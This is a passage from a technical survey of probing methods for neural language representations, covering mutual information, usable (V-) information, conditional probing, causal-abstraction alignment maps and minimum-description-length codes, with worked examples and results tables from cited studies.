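The data-processing inequality states that no function of a variable can hold more information about a label than the variable itself. A frozen network is a function of the sentence $S$, so its representation cannot tell us more about parts of speech than the sentence does. This is a ceiling. To show that the network reaches it, Pimentel and colleagues assume that no two words in context ever get the same vector, whether they come from different sentences or from different positions in one sentence. Some function $g$ can then recover the sentence from the representation, and applying the inequality a second time gives

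$$I(T;S) \ge I(T;R) \ge I(T;g(R)) = I(T;S)$$

The first and last terms are the same, so all the terms are equal. This means the representation contains exactly as much information about the label as the sentence does.

Pimentel and colleagues call the uniqueness assumption mild, because there are only countably many sentences to place in a continuous space. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, have since proved a version of it for decoder-only transformers, the design used by GPT-2 and many later language models. If the starting weights are random and the activation functions are smooth, two different prompts produce different final states with probability one, before training and after any finite number of training steps. In billions of comparisons on six models, they found no collisions, or different prompts with the same final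 state. The proof does not cover BERT, which is not decoder-only, and it assumes exact real numbers. Quantisation, which rounds a network's numbers to a small set of values, can create collisions.

In a decoder-only model, the state at a word depends only on the text up to that word, so it can hold at most the information in that text. This limit is the same for all such models at the same word, so it does not help to tell them apart. If the assumption holds, mutual information is the same for every model and every layer, even in a network with random weights. Pimentel and colleagues accept this consequence and conclude that we would learn about language from perfect probes, not about representations.

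SIPIT, an algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues, illustrates that information can be present without being easy to extract. It reconstructs a prompt from the states at one layer, one position at a time, by running the network on candidate words until one produces the matching state. It needs the states at every position. Recovery from the last state alone is possible in principle, but they leave an efficient method to future work. The activations therefore contain the whole text, but the "probe" that extracts it has to include the network itself.

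### What the gain over word vectors measures

Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT's score with those of two baselines that represent each word without using the rest of the sentence. One was fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector learned from a large body of text. The other, the one-hot baseline, gives each word its own arbitrary vector, which training adjusts along with the probe. They defined the gain as the uncertainty remaining with a baseline minus the uncertainty remaining with BERT. For each estimate, they trained 50 MLP probes with randomly chosen settings and kept the one that did best on validation data.

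| Task and language | Label entropy | Left after BERT | Left after fastText | Left after one-hot | Gain over fastText |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, English | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.16 (4.4%) |
| Part of speech, Korean | 3.04 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 1.15 | 0.27 (8.8%) |
| Part of speech, Tamil | 3.15 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 1.57 | −0.11 (−3.5%) |
| Part of speech, Turkish | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.88 | −0.13 (−4.2%) |
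| Dependency label, English | 4.48 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 1.35 | 0.55 (12.2%) |
| Dependency label, Turkish | 3.95 | 1.12 | 1.17 | 2.01 | 0.05 (1.2%) |

Across eleven languages, BERT's gain over fastText on part-of-speech tagging ranged from −4.2% to 8.8% and was positive in only five. On dependency labels, which name the grammatical relation between two words, the gain ranged from 1.2% to 12.2%. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that BERT encodes little more about syntax than a simple baseline does. However, their percentages are shares of the total label entropy, most of which disappears once we know the word. BERT removes a substantial share of the uncertainty that fastText leaves in English, about 41% for parts of speech and 55% for dependency labels.

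The negative gains show that the method's estimates can be wrong, because in theory the gain cannot be negative when the word can always be recovered from its BERT vector. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the negative values to the finite training data, which made it harder for the probe to approximate the true probabilities from BERT than from fastText. Each cross-entropy is an upper bound, but the difference between two upper bounds does not bound the gain, so the estimate can be too high or too low.

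The two baselines show even more clearly that the experiment largely measured how easily a probe could extract information, although it was meant to estimate how much was present. As long as every word has its own fastText vector, both baselines identify the word and nothing else, so they hold the same information about the tag. But in Tamil, with about 6,300 training words, the remaining uncertainty about the tag was 0.47 bits with fastText and 1.57 bits with the other baseline. FastText gives similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts, which lets a probe make good guesses about words that were not in its training data. Pimentel and colleagues end by calling for a formal definition of ease of extraction.

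### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, had proposed such a definition two months earlier. They limit the predictor to a chosen family $\mathcal{V}$, which in probing is the probe family, and define the remaining uncertainty as the lowest expected loss that any member of the family can reach:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid R) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[R](T)\big]$$

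(The infimum, "inf", is the value that the best members approach, even if none of them reaches it exactly.) $H_{\mathcal{V}}(T)$ is the lowest loss without any input, and the usable information, or $\mathcal{V}$-information, is the difference:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to T) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(T) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid R)$$

The family $\mathcal{V}$ must include predictors that ignore the input, as a linear probe does when its weights are all zero. This guarantees that usable information is never negative. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information.

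The XOR task, where the label is "yes" when exactly one of $a$ and $b$ is 1, shows how the two measures can differ. Suppose the four cases are equally common, so that the label has an entropy of 1 bit. A linear probe assigns each case a score $z_{ab}$, the log-odds of "yes". The scores come from a weighted sum, so

$$z_{00} + z_{11} = z_{10} + z_{01}$$

A good probe would need the two scores on the left to be negative and the two on the right to be positive, but both pairs have the same average, $m$. Because the loss is convex, its average over the four cases is at least

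$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1+e^{m}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1+e^{-m})$$

This is smallest at $m = 0$, where it equals 1 bit. No linear probe can do better than guessing, so the usable information is $1 - 1 = 0$.

If the probe also receives the product $ab$ as a third number, it can use the score $k(a + b - 2ab - \tfrac{1}{2})$, which is positive for "yes" and negative for "no". As $k$ grows, the loss approaches 0 and the usable information becomes 1 bit.

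| Probe family | From $(a, b)$ | From $(a, b, ab)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| MLP with two hidden units | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| All functions (mutual information) | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Computing $ab$ increases the usable information for a linear probe, so usable information does not obey the data-processing inequality. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. The encrypted text and the plain text have the same mutual information with any label, because unlimited computation could break the code, but a reader with ordinary abilities can use only the plain text. A network can likewise increase usable information by processing a sentence so that its grammar is easier to extract.

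Usable information also depends on how common each input is. With the same rule and probe family, if both features are on in only one input in fifty and the other three cases are equally common, a linear probe can extract about 0.6 bits from $a$ and $b$ alone.

V-information is also easier to estimate from data than mutual information, at least for simple families. Xu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the estimation error with two terms, one that grows with the complexity of the family and one that is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples. A very large family brings back the estimation problems that produced BERT's negative gains.

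In *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, Pimentel and Cotterell (2021) revised their original argument. They wrote that mutual information describes what someone who knew the true probabilities could extract, whereas a probe has to learn from a limited number of examples. Their replacement measures what a learner can extract after seeing a given amount of data. Under certain conditions, this measure approaches usable information as the data grow, or mutual information if the model family contains the true probabilities. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to training data and argues that computation can create information for an observer with limited computing power.

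### The choice of probe family

Usable information breaks the tie between models, but its value depends on the probe family. Suppose model A represents an input by the two numbers $a$ and $b$, and model B by a single number that equals the XOR label for 90% of inputs of each class. A linear probe can extract 0 bits from A and about 0.53 from B. An MLP probe can extract 1 bit from A and still only 0.53 from B. B therefore ranks higher with linear probes and A ranks higher with MLP probes. Both rankings are correct, so we can't say which of these two models represents the property better without specifying the probe family.

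In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) describe the choice of probe family as a hypothesis about how the network encodes the property. They say the reasons for choosing a family must come from outside the theory. They accept the proof that mutual information is the same for every model. Pimentel and colleagues had concluded from it that probing might make little sense, but Hewitt and colleagues concluded that probing had never been about mutual information. This seems right for comparisons between models, because a measure that cannot separate a trained network from a random one does not capture what researchers hope to learn from such comparisons.

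*Behavior and Representation in Open-Weight Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization* (2025) uses linear and nonlinear probes to look for features of optimisation problems in language models. It explicitly treats a good score as evidence that a property is decodable "under the chosen probe family".

### Conditional probing

Researchers who want to know what a network adds to its input usually subtract a baseline's score from the representation's score. Hewitt and colleagues point out that the difference can be negative even when the representation contains information the baseline lacks. For example, a representation might encode parts of speech only for words whose tag depends on context, which is exactly the information missing from plain word vectors. It would still score below the word vectors, because most words have the same tag in nearly every context.

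Conditional probing gives the baseline $B$ to both probes. One probe reads the baseline together with the representation, the other reads the baseline together with a row of zeros, and the difference between their scores estimates

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to T \mid B) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid B) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid B, R)$$

With unlimited probes, this would be the same as ordinary subtraction whenever the baseline can be recovered from the representation, as Pimentel and colleagues proved for their gain. The two can differ with a limited family of probes, because the probe may be unable to extract the baseline's information from the representation.

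Hewitt and colleagues used this to return to a question that Hewitt and Liang had left open. ELMo's first layer gives better part-of-speech scores than its second, but perhaps only because word identity is easier to read there. They trained linear probes on both layers, with ELMo's context-free word vectors as the baseline. The results are in bits:

| Property | Subtraction, layer 1 | Subtraction, layer 2 | Conditional, layer 1 | Conditional, layer 2 |
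|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 17 tags | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Part of speech, fine-grained | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Dependency label | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

For the 17 tags, the gap between the layers shrinks from 0.04 bits to 0.02, and for the fine-grained tags from 0.04 to 0.01. Much of layer 2's apparent deficit was therefore in information that the word vectors already supplied, as Hewitt and Liang had suspected. Layer 1 stays slightly ahead, but gaps this small are weak evidence. For sentiment on layer 1, the conditional value is 0.01 lower than the subtracted one, although in theory it cannot be lower, because a probe can always ignore the baseline. Rounding and imperfect training can evidently produce differences of that size.

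In RoBERTa, a twelve-layer successor to BERT, subtraction suggested that part-of-speech information fades in the later layers, but conditional probing showed that the part-of-speech information missing from the word vectors lasts much deeper into the network. Conditioning did not change the trends for named entities and sentiment.

The conditional value does not always measure what the representation holds by itself. In the XOR task, let the baseline be $a$ and $b$ and the representation be the product $ab$. A linear probe can extract nothing from the baseline and 0.31 bits from $ab$ alone, but conditional probing assigns the full 1 bit to $ab$ because the probe can succeed only by combining $ab$ with the baseline.

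### Matching the probe to the network

The network's design gives one reason from outside the theory for choosing a family. In *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) propose that a probe should have exactly the same architecture as the component that reads the representation, so that its score estimates how much that component could extract. This gives a linear probe for the last layer of an image classifier, as Alain and Bengio had argued, but may give a different kind of probe for other layers.

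Their example is the attention head, the part of a transformer that combines information from different words. A head multiplies the words' vectors by two matrices, $K$ and $Q$, and turns the results into weights that determine how much each word draws on every other word. The probe computes weights in the same way but learns new matrices. It finds the probability of a syntax tree by multiplying the weights along the tree's edges and dividing by the sum of these products over all possible trees.

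Pimentel and colleagues estimated that an English sentence carries 31.2 bits of information about its syntax tree. They could use this figure as the ceiling for every model because the mutual information is the same for all of them.

| Model | Best layer | Extractable by the attention probe | Share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 7 | 28.0 bits | 90% |
| ALBERT | 7 | 27.7 bits | 89% |
| RoBERTa | 9 | 25.5 bits | 82% |

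The probe extracted far less from an untrained network, so training must have made the trees easier to extract. A more restricted probe with $K = Q$, similar to earlier syntax probes, extracted at most 23 bits in English. This simpler probe missed five bits that an attention head could extract, which is a good argument against choosing a probe for its simplicity alone.

The principle concerns what a component could use, which may differ from what it does use. When Pimentel and colleagues computed trees from the weights of BERT's own attention heads, no head came close to reproducing the syntax. The information may be spread over several heads, or the network may not use it in this form. The principle also makes some models harder to compare. The same kind of probe suits BERT and RoBERTa because both have attention heads, but models with different components require different probes. The scores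 then show how much each model could use, but not which representation is easier for the same probe to read.

### The same problem with interventions

Researchers who want to know what information a network uses often turn from probes to interventions, but they still have to choose a family of functions. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) shows this for causal abstraction, which tests whether a network implements a proposed algorithm. In one task, the network continues sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order of the names.

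To test the algorithm, researchers look for a part of the network's activations that plays the role of this variable. They first convert the activations into new coordinates with an invertible function called an alignment map. They then copy the chosen part from a run on one sentence into a run on another, convert the result back with the map's inverse, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The share of correct predictions is the interchange intervention accuracy. Researchers usually restrict the map to linear functions, much as they restrict a probe.

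Sutter and colleagues prove that without such a restriction, a perfect alignment exists between the network and any algorithm for the task, under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
2. Every layer gives different inputs different activations.
3. At every layer, some vector of activations leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, computed in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
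5. The network solves the task.

The second assumption is essentially the one used to prove the tie between models. Both proofs assume that the activations still identify the input, so a sufficiently complex function can map them to whatever the researcher is looking for.

In the experiments, nonlinear maps aligned the name-order algorithm even with networks that could not do the task. The alignment was perfect for Pythia language models with random weights. The 410-million-parameter Pythia model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but the most complex map reached nearly perfect accuracy at every stage of training. The accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's own performance. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them to think the network encodes the variable linearly, though they cannot formally justify the inference.

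The theorem is less of a problem in practice than it sounds, because it proves only that a perfect map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data. Sutter and colleagues compare it to extreme overfitting. Their trained maps worked on unseen sentences but failed when the names in those sentences were new, so a simple test with new names would have exposed the false alignments. In another experiment, on a small network that compares pairs of inputs, none of their maps aligned one particular algorithm of the three at better than about 50%. They suspect that the nonlinear map was too small.

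The usual response is to keep the map linear. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) offers some support for this, noting that nobody had yet found a causal variable with a nonlinear representation in a pretrained large language model, although there are examples in small networks trained on toy tasks. This is weak evidence, because a search with linear tools would tend to miss such variables. Linear maps can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (2026) proves that some of them can link causally unrelated features into an imitation of the proposed variable. In one experiment, such a map made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

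## Measuring the effort a probe needs: description length and sample size

Usable information depends on the probe family, but not on how hard the best probe in that family is to find. Two representations can have the same usable information for linear probes even if finding the best probe takes a hundred labelled examples for one and a hundred thousand for the other. Voita and Titov, in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this effort in bits. They treat the probe as a way of sending the labels to someone who already has the representations, and count the bits needed to describe the probe and correct its mistakes.

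### Labels as a message

Suppose Alice has a set of representations with their labels, and Bob has only the representations. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If she knows nothing about which labels are likely, she can use the uniform code, which uses $\log_2 K$ bits per label, where $K$ is the number of classes. That is 1 bit for a yes-or-no label and about 5.5 bits for one of 45 part-of-speech tags.

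If Alice and Bob share a probe, she can do better. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* explains the standard result behind this: for any probability distribution, there is a code that spends $-\log_2 p$ bits on an outcome of probability $p$. A label to which the probe gives a probability of 0.99 costs about 0.015 bits, and one to which it gives 0.01 costs 6.6 bits. (Fractions of a bit make sense because the code covers many labels at once.) The whole message costs

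$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

where $x_i$ is a representation and $y_i$ its label. This is just the probe's cross-entropy, added up over the labels.

However, Bob does not have the trained probe. If the probe were not counted in the codelength, Alice could use one that had memorised every label in her dataset, and she would have nothing left to send. The codelength must therefore include the bits Bob needs to rebuild the probe. Voita and Titov use two codes, which count these bits in different ways.

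### The variational code

The direct way is to send the probe's weights first and then the labels, but sending the exact weights would take far too many bits. The probe in Voita and Titov's main experiment has about two million weights, which would take 66 million bits at 32 bits each, whereas the uniform code needs only about 5 million bits for all the labels.

The variational code saves most of this cost by replacing each exact weight with a probability distribution:

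$$L^{\text{var}} = \mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) + \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \beta}\big[L_\theta\big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\beta$ for their distribution after training. $L_\theta$ is the codelength that the formula above gives for a probe with weights $\theta$, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages it over $\beta$. The prior $\alpha$ is a distribution that Alice and Bob agreed on before she looked at the labels. The first term is the number of bits needed to send the weights, and the second is the number needed to send the labels. If a weight's exact value hardly matters, its distribution can stay close to the prior, and sending it takes almost no bits. A weight that must be precise, or far from the values the prior makes likely, takes more.

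Training minimises the total number of bits for the labels and the weights, so the probe becomes more complex only where this saves more bits on the labels than it adds for the weights. Voita and Titov chose a prior that encourages sparse weights, so training also removes hidden units that save fewer bits than they add.

### The online code

The online code, also called the prequential code, never sends any weights. Alice and Bob agree on the probe's architecture, its random seed and the training procedure. She sends a first block of $t_1$ labels with the uniform code. Both of them then train the same probe on that block, and she uses it to encode the next block. They train a new probe on everything sent so far, and continue like this until Bob has all the labels. If the blocks end at $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S = n$, the total is

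$$L^{\text{online}} = t_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{s=1}^{S-1} \ell_s, \qquad \ell_s = \sum_{j=t_s+1}^{t_{s+1}} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_s(y_j \mid x_j)}$$

where $\ell_s$ is the cost of the block that follows label $t_s$, and $q_s$ is the probability that the probe trained on the first $t_s$ labels gives to a label.

As an example, take 100 binary labels in blocks of 10, 10, 30 and 50, and two representations, A and B:

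| Labels in the block | Labels already sent | A, bits per label | A, cost | B, bits per label | B, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1.0 | 10 | 1.0 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.9 | 9 |
| 30 | 20 | 0.3 | 9 | 0.7 | 21 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.2 | 10 | 0.2 | 10 |
| **Total** | | | **34** | | **50** |

Both probes end with the same loss, 0.2 bits per label, but the code for A is 16 bits shorter because its probe learned faster.

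The online code has no separate term for the probe, but Voita and Titov recover one by subtracting the number of bits the labels would take if Bob had the final probe from the start. If the final loss is 0.2 bits, this is 20 bits for either representation, which leaves 14 bits for A's probe and 30 for B's. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) calls the same quantity the regret of the code and uses it as a penalty for model complexity. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes it as the area between the learning curve and the final loss, so a simple model is one that needs few examples to learn. The size of the penalty depends on the whole training procedure. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out that the online code depends on the learning algorithm and has no explicit term for complexity.

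The online code is the easier of the two to use because it needs only an ordinary probe and several training runs. Voita and Titov ended their blocks at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% and so on up to 25%, 50% and 100% of the data, so they trained ten probes. The last block therefore contains half of the labels, and the probe that encodes it has trained on the other half.

### Part-of-speech tagging on ELMo

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment on ELMo, with the same part-of-speech tags and the same control task, which gives each word type a random tag. They trained an MLP probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units on about 950,000 labels. Layer 0 contains ELMo's context-independent word vectors. Codelengths are in kbits (thousands of bits).

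| Layer | Accuracy, real | Accuracy, control | Variational, real | Variational, control | Online, real | Online, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 163 | 267 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 85 | 470 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 103 | 612 | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, probes are more accurate on the control task than on the real one, but the control task's code is much longer. Voita and Titov checked this in ten probe settings, with one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. The control task had the longer code in all ten settings and the higher accuracy in eight, all except the two with 50 units.

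They conclude that codelength is right here and accuracy is wrong. That criticism of accuracy is a little too harsh. A word's layer-0 vector is the same in every sentence, so it can determine the control label completely, whereas the part of speech often depends on context. The higher accuracy on the control task correctly shows that a probe can predict control labels from layer 0 better than it can predict parts of speech.

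The long code for the control task is also partly guaranteed, because Bob has to receive each word type's random label at least once and no representation can help him guess it. With 10,000 word types and 4 bits of uncertainty per label, for example, the message would need 40,000 bits on average. The result confirms that codelength increases when labels have to be memorised, as it should. It is weaker evidence that codelength ranks representations correctly on real properties, where nobody knows the right order.

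The size of the pruned probes is a more concrete measure of effort. On layer 1, the variational probe kept 55 and 35 units in its two hidden layers for the real task, and 272 and 260 for the control task. Training determined these sizes, whereas Hewitt and Liang had to search by hand for a probe of suitable size.

Codelength was also more stable than accuracy when the random seed changed. The accuracy ranking of layers 1 and 2 reversed between two seeds, from 97.48 and 97.31 with one to 97.38 and 97.48 with the other. Over five seeds, the codelengths of the layers stayed well apart. Across the ten probe settings, the variational code for the real task on layer 1 was always between 82 and 85 kbits, and the online code was between 87 and 96 kbits.

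Voita and Titov conclude that MDL probes (probes scored by minimum description length) need no search for good settings. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) adopts their method partly because ordinary probe results depend heavily on hyperparameters. But the online code length for the control task on layer 1 still ranged from 477 to 790 kbits across the same ten settings. All ten were MLPs, so the experiment does not show whether a linear probe would give the same ranking.

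### Codelength against selectivity

Codelength and selectivity were both meant to correct accuracy for what the probe contributes, but they rank ELMo's two upper layers in opposite orders. Layer 1 has the shorter code, at 85 kbits compared with 103 for layer 2, whereas layer 2 has the higher selectivity, as Hewitt and Liang had found. Based on the accuracies in the table above, selectivity is 7.9 points for layer 2 and 5.6 for layer 1.

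The two measures disagree because selectivity depends on the control task, not because they use different units. Subtracting the real task's codelength from the control task's gives a version of selectivity in bits, and layer 2 still scores higher than layer 1, at 509 kbits to 385. Word identity is clearer in layer 1, which can shorten the code for the real tags but lowers selectivity.

Codelength is therefore suitable for measuring how much effort a probe needs to learn parts of speech from a layer, by any means, but it cannot show how much the layer adds to word identity. Conditional probing measures that more directly than selectivity does, and it gave almost equal results for the two layers.

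### Random networks again

Voita and Titov also compared ELMo with a copy that kept the trained word vectors but had random weights above them. They used seven tasks, with a larger dataset for part-of-speech tagging. These are the variational codelengths for four of the tasks, in kbits:

| Task | Layer 0 | Trained, layer 1 | Trained, layer 2 | Random, layer 1 | Random, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
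| Part of speech | 483 | 209 | 252 | 273 | 273 |
| Phrase type | 1,181 | 603 | 719 | 877 | 875 |
| Coreference | 57.4 | 50.3 | 56.8 | 54.5 | 54.3 |
| Relation between two nouns | 11.5 | 8.0 | 8.4 | 9.7 | 9.7 |

(Coreference means deciding whether two expressions refer to the same thing.)

On part-of-speech tagging, layer 1 of the trained network is only 2.1 points more accurate than layer 1 of the random one (97.8 against 95.7), but the random network's code is 31% longer, so codelength shows the difference more clearly. Random layer 1 still shortens the variational code by 210 kbits, compared with 274 kbits for trained layer 1. Voita and Titov say that the random network gains at most half as much from context as the trained one, but this is not true of part-of-speech tagging when the gain is measured in bits.

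The variational and online codes usually agree, but they sometimes differ when a comparison is close. On coreference, the variational code for layer 2 is slightly shorter with random weights than with trained ones, while the online code is clearly shorter with trained weights (55 kbits against 65). For the trained network, on both named entities and relations between nouns, the variational code is shorter for layer 1 and the online code is very slightly shorter for layer 2.

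### Dependence on the prior

In the variational code, the number of bits needed to send a probe's weights depends on a prior that the researcher chooses. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) object in *Pareto Probing* that a researcher can always "hack" this prior to favour some probes over others, even when the result has little to do with our intuitions about complexity. In the extreme case, a prior could put half its probability on one particular set of two million weights, and Alice could then send them all using a single bit.

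Ordinary priors have the same problem in a milder form. Suppose training leaves a weight with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and the prior is a normal distribution centred on zero. The cost of the weight depends on the prior's standard deviation:

| Prior's standard deviation | Cost of the weight |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 72.1 bits |
| 1 | 3.3 bits |
| 10 | 5.9 bits |

The scale of the activations matters for the same reason. If a network's activations were ten times larger, the probe could make the same predictions with weights ten times smaller. With a prior standard deviation of 1, the description length of this weight would rise from 3.3 to 5.9 bits, even though only the representation's units had changed.

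The objection also applies to the online code, even though that code has no explicit prior. The probe's architecture, starting weights and training procedure act as a prior because they determine which rules it learns quickly.

Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, choose the prior separately for each representation. They score each representation by its Bayesian evidence, the probability that the probe family assigns to all the labels when its predictions are averaged over the prior. They calculate this for linear and MLP probes with many strengths of weight decay and keep the highest value.

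Evidence is closely related to codelength. By the chain rule of probability,

$$-\log_2 p(y_{1:n} \mid x_{1:n}) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p(y_i \mid y_{1:i-1}, x_{1:i})$$

The right-hand side is an online code that sends one label at a time, with predictions updated by Bayes' rule. With the same prior, the variational code is never shorter than this online code. The two codes therefore approximate the same quantity, which helps explain why they usually agree.

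Across 28 tasks, Immer and colleagues never found a random representation with higher evidence than a trained one. A linear probe was enough for random representations, whereas BERT's representations sometimes did better with an MLP. The search removes the arbitrary choice of a single prior, but the result still depends on which priors and architectures the search includes. Strictly, Alice would also have to tell Bob which prior she had picked, which adds little to the description length when there are only a few options, and more when the search is large.

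### When more data reverses the ranking

Codelength also depends on how many labels there are to send. Suppose representation C costs 0.4 bits per label from beginning to end. Representation D costs 1 bit for each of the first 100 labels, while its probe is still learning, and 0.1 bits for each one after that. For $n$ labels, with $n$ at least 100, the totals are

$$L_C = 0.4n \qquad L_D = 100 + 0.1(n - 100) = 90 + 0.1n$$

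| Labels | C | D | Shorter code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 bits | 100 bits | C |
| 200 | 80 bits | 110 bits | C |
| 300 | 120 bits | 120 bits | tie |
| 1,000 | 400 bits | 190 bits | D |

C has the shorter code with fewer than 300 labels, and D has the shorter code with more. D's final loss drops below C's earlier, once D's probe has learned from 100 labels. Between 100 and 300 labels, comparing final losses therefore favors D, while comparing code lengths still favors C.

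*Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) gives a theoretical example of the same effect. The label is the parity of a hidden selection of $d$ input bits (whether an odd number of them are 1), which extends exclusive or from two bits to many. One representation is a noisy copy of the label, which is useful immediately, but more examples don't improve the predictions. The other is the raw input, which is useless until the probe has seen about $d$ suitable examples and then allows perfect predictions. The example assumes a probe that can solve the resulting equations by Gaussian elimination, which ordinary probes do not do. C behaves much like a noisy copy that is wrong for 8% of inputs, with which each label would take about 0.4 bits to encode.

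Curves also cross in real experiments. In Zhang and Bowman's experiment, the random network beat the autoencoder with all the data but lost to it with 1% of the data. Whitney and colleagues looked for crossings by plotting a probe's loss on new examples against the number of examples it had trained on. On this graph, an ordinary probe score is the height of the curve at one dataset size, and the online codelength is the area under the curve up to that size. Either measure could produce a different ranking with a larger or smaller dataset.

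Dividing a codelength by the size of the dataset does not remove its dependence on that size. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) uses the online code to look for phonological features in models that inflect words. To compare languages with datasets of different sizes, it uses a compression score, which is the uniform codelength divided by the online codelength. The score for C is 2.5 at any size, but the score for D rises from 1.8 at 200 labels to 5.3 at 1,000. A language with more data can therefore get a higher score even if its representations are no better.

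An uneven mix of labels can also raise the compression score. If 95% of binary labels are "no", a code based only on label frequencies needs about 0.29 bits per label, which gives a compression score of 3.5 without using the representations. Voita and Titov mention this frequency-based code as an alternative baseline, and comparing the online code with it would remove the effect.

The problem is smaller when everything in the comparison uses the same examples. Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, apply the online code to explanations of a model's answers instead of its activations. An explanation method gives each word in the model's input an importance score. A probe then uses the five highest scores for the supplied text to predict whether the model took its answer from that text or from memory.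 A method ranks higher if the probe needs fewer bits per answer. For a given model and dataset, the probe gets the same number of answers for every method, so no method gains from having more data, although a larger dataset could still change the ranking.

### Fixing the loss instead of the dataset

Whitney and colleagues propose to fix a target loss, $\varepsilon$, and measure what it takes to reach it. Let $L(i)$ be the expected loss on new examples of a probe trained on $i$ examples. Their first measure is the surplus description length:

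$$\mathrm{SDL}(\varepsilon) = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \max\big(0,\; L(i) - \varepsilon\big)$$

This adds up only the part of the loss above the target. Once the probe has reached the target and stays there, further labels cost nothing, so the total no longer grows with the dataset. The second measure, $\varepsilon$ sample complexity, is the smallest number of training examples that brings the loss down to the target:

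$$\varepsilon\mathrm{SC} = \min\{\, n : L(n) \le \varepsilon \,\}$$

For representations A and B, a target of 0.2 bits gives these surplus description lengths, block by block:

$$\text{A: } 10(0.8) + 10(0.3) + 30(0.1) + 50(0) = 14 \text{ bits}$$

$$\text{B: } 10(0.8) + 10(0.7) + 30(0.5) + 50(0) = 30 \text{ bits}$$

These numbers match the earlier figures for probe effort because the target equals the final loss. Both probes first reach a loss of 0.2 after 50 labels, to within the block size, so their sample complexity is tied at this target. At a target of 0.3, A needs 20 labels and B needs 50, and their surplus description lengths are 9 and 25 bits.

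Whitney and colleagues tested the measures on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with three representations: the last hidden layer of a network trained on photographs of objects, the raw pixels, and the eight-number code of an autoencoder trained on the digits. The target was 0.1. They measured information in nats, which are about 1.44 bits each.

| Training labels | Measure | Photograph network | Pixels | Autoencoder |
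|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Loss | 0.88 | 1.54 | 0.70 |
| 60 | Online codelength | 123 | 147 | 94 |
| 60 | Surplus description length | over 117 | over 141 | over 88 |
| 31,936 | Loss | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 31,936 | Online codelength | 2,165 | 5,002 | 4,898 |
| 31,936 | Surplus description length | 261 | 1,837 | over 1,705 |
| 31,936 | Sample complexity | 3,395 | 31,936 | over 31,936 |

With 60 labels, the autoencoder has the lowest loss and the shortest code. With 31,936 labels, the photograph network is best by both measures, and the autoencoder has the highest loss. The autoencoder's code is still slightly shorter than that of the pixels, because code length also reflects its lower loss when there were few labels. At 60 labels, the new measures give only lower bounds, which indicate that no probe has yet solved the task, and so they don't rank the representations.

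The second experiment used ELMo's layers and part-of-speech tags, again with a target of 0.1. With 461 labels, layer 0 had the shortest code (885, against 1,009 for layer 1 and 1,018 for layer 2). With 474,838 labels, layer 1 had the shortest (52,649, against 65,469 for layer 2 and 92,403 for layer 0). Layer 1 reached the target with 237,967 labels, layer 2 needed all 474,838, and layer 0 never reached it. In the reported figures, layer 1 had the lowest loss at both dataset sizes, though only by 0.74 to 0.75 at 461 labels. Whitney and colleagues nevertheless say that the best layer by loss also changed with dataset size.

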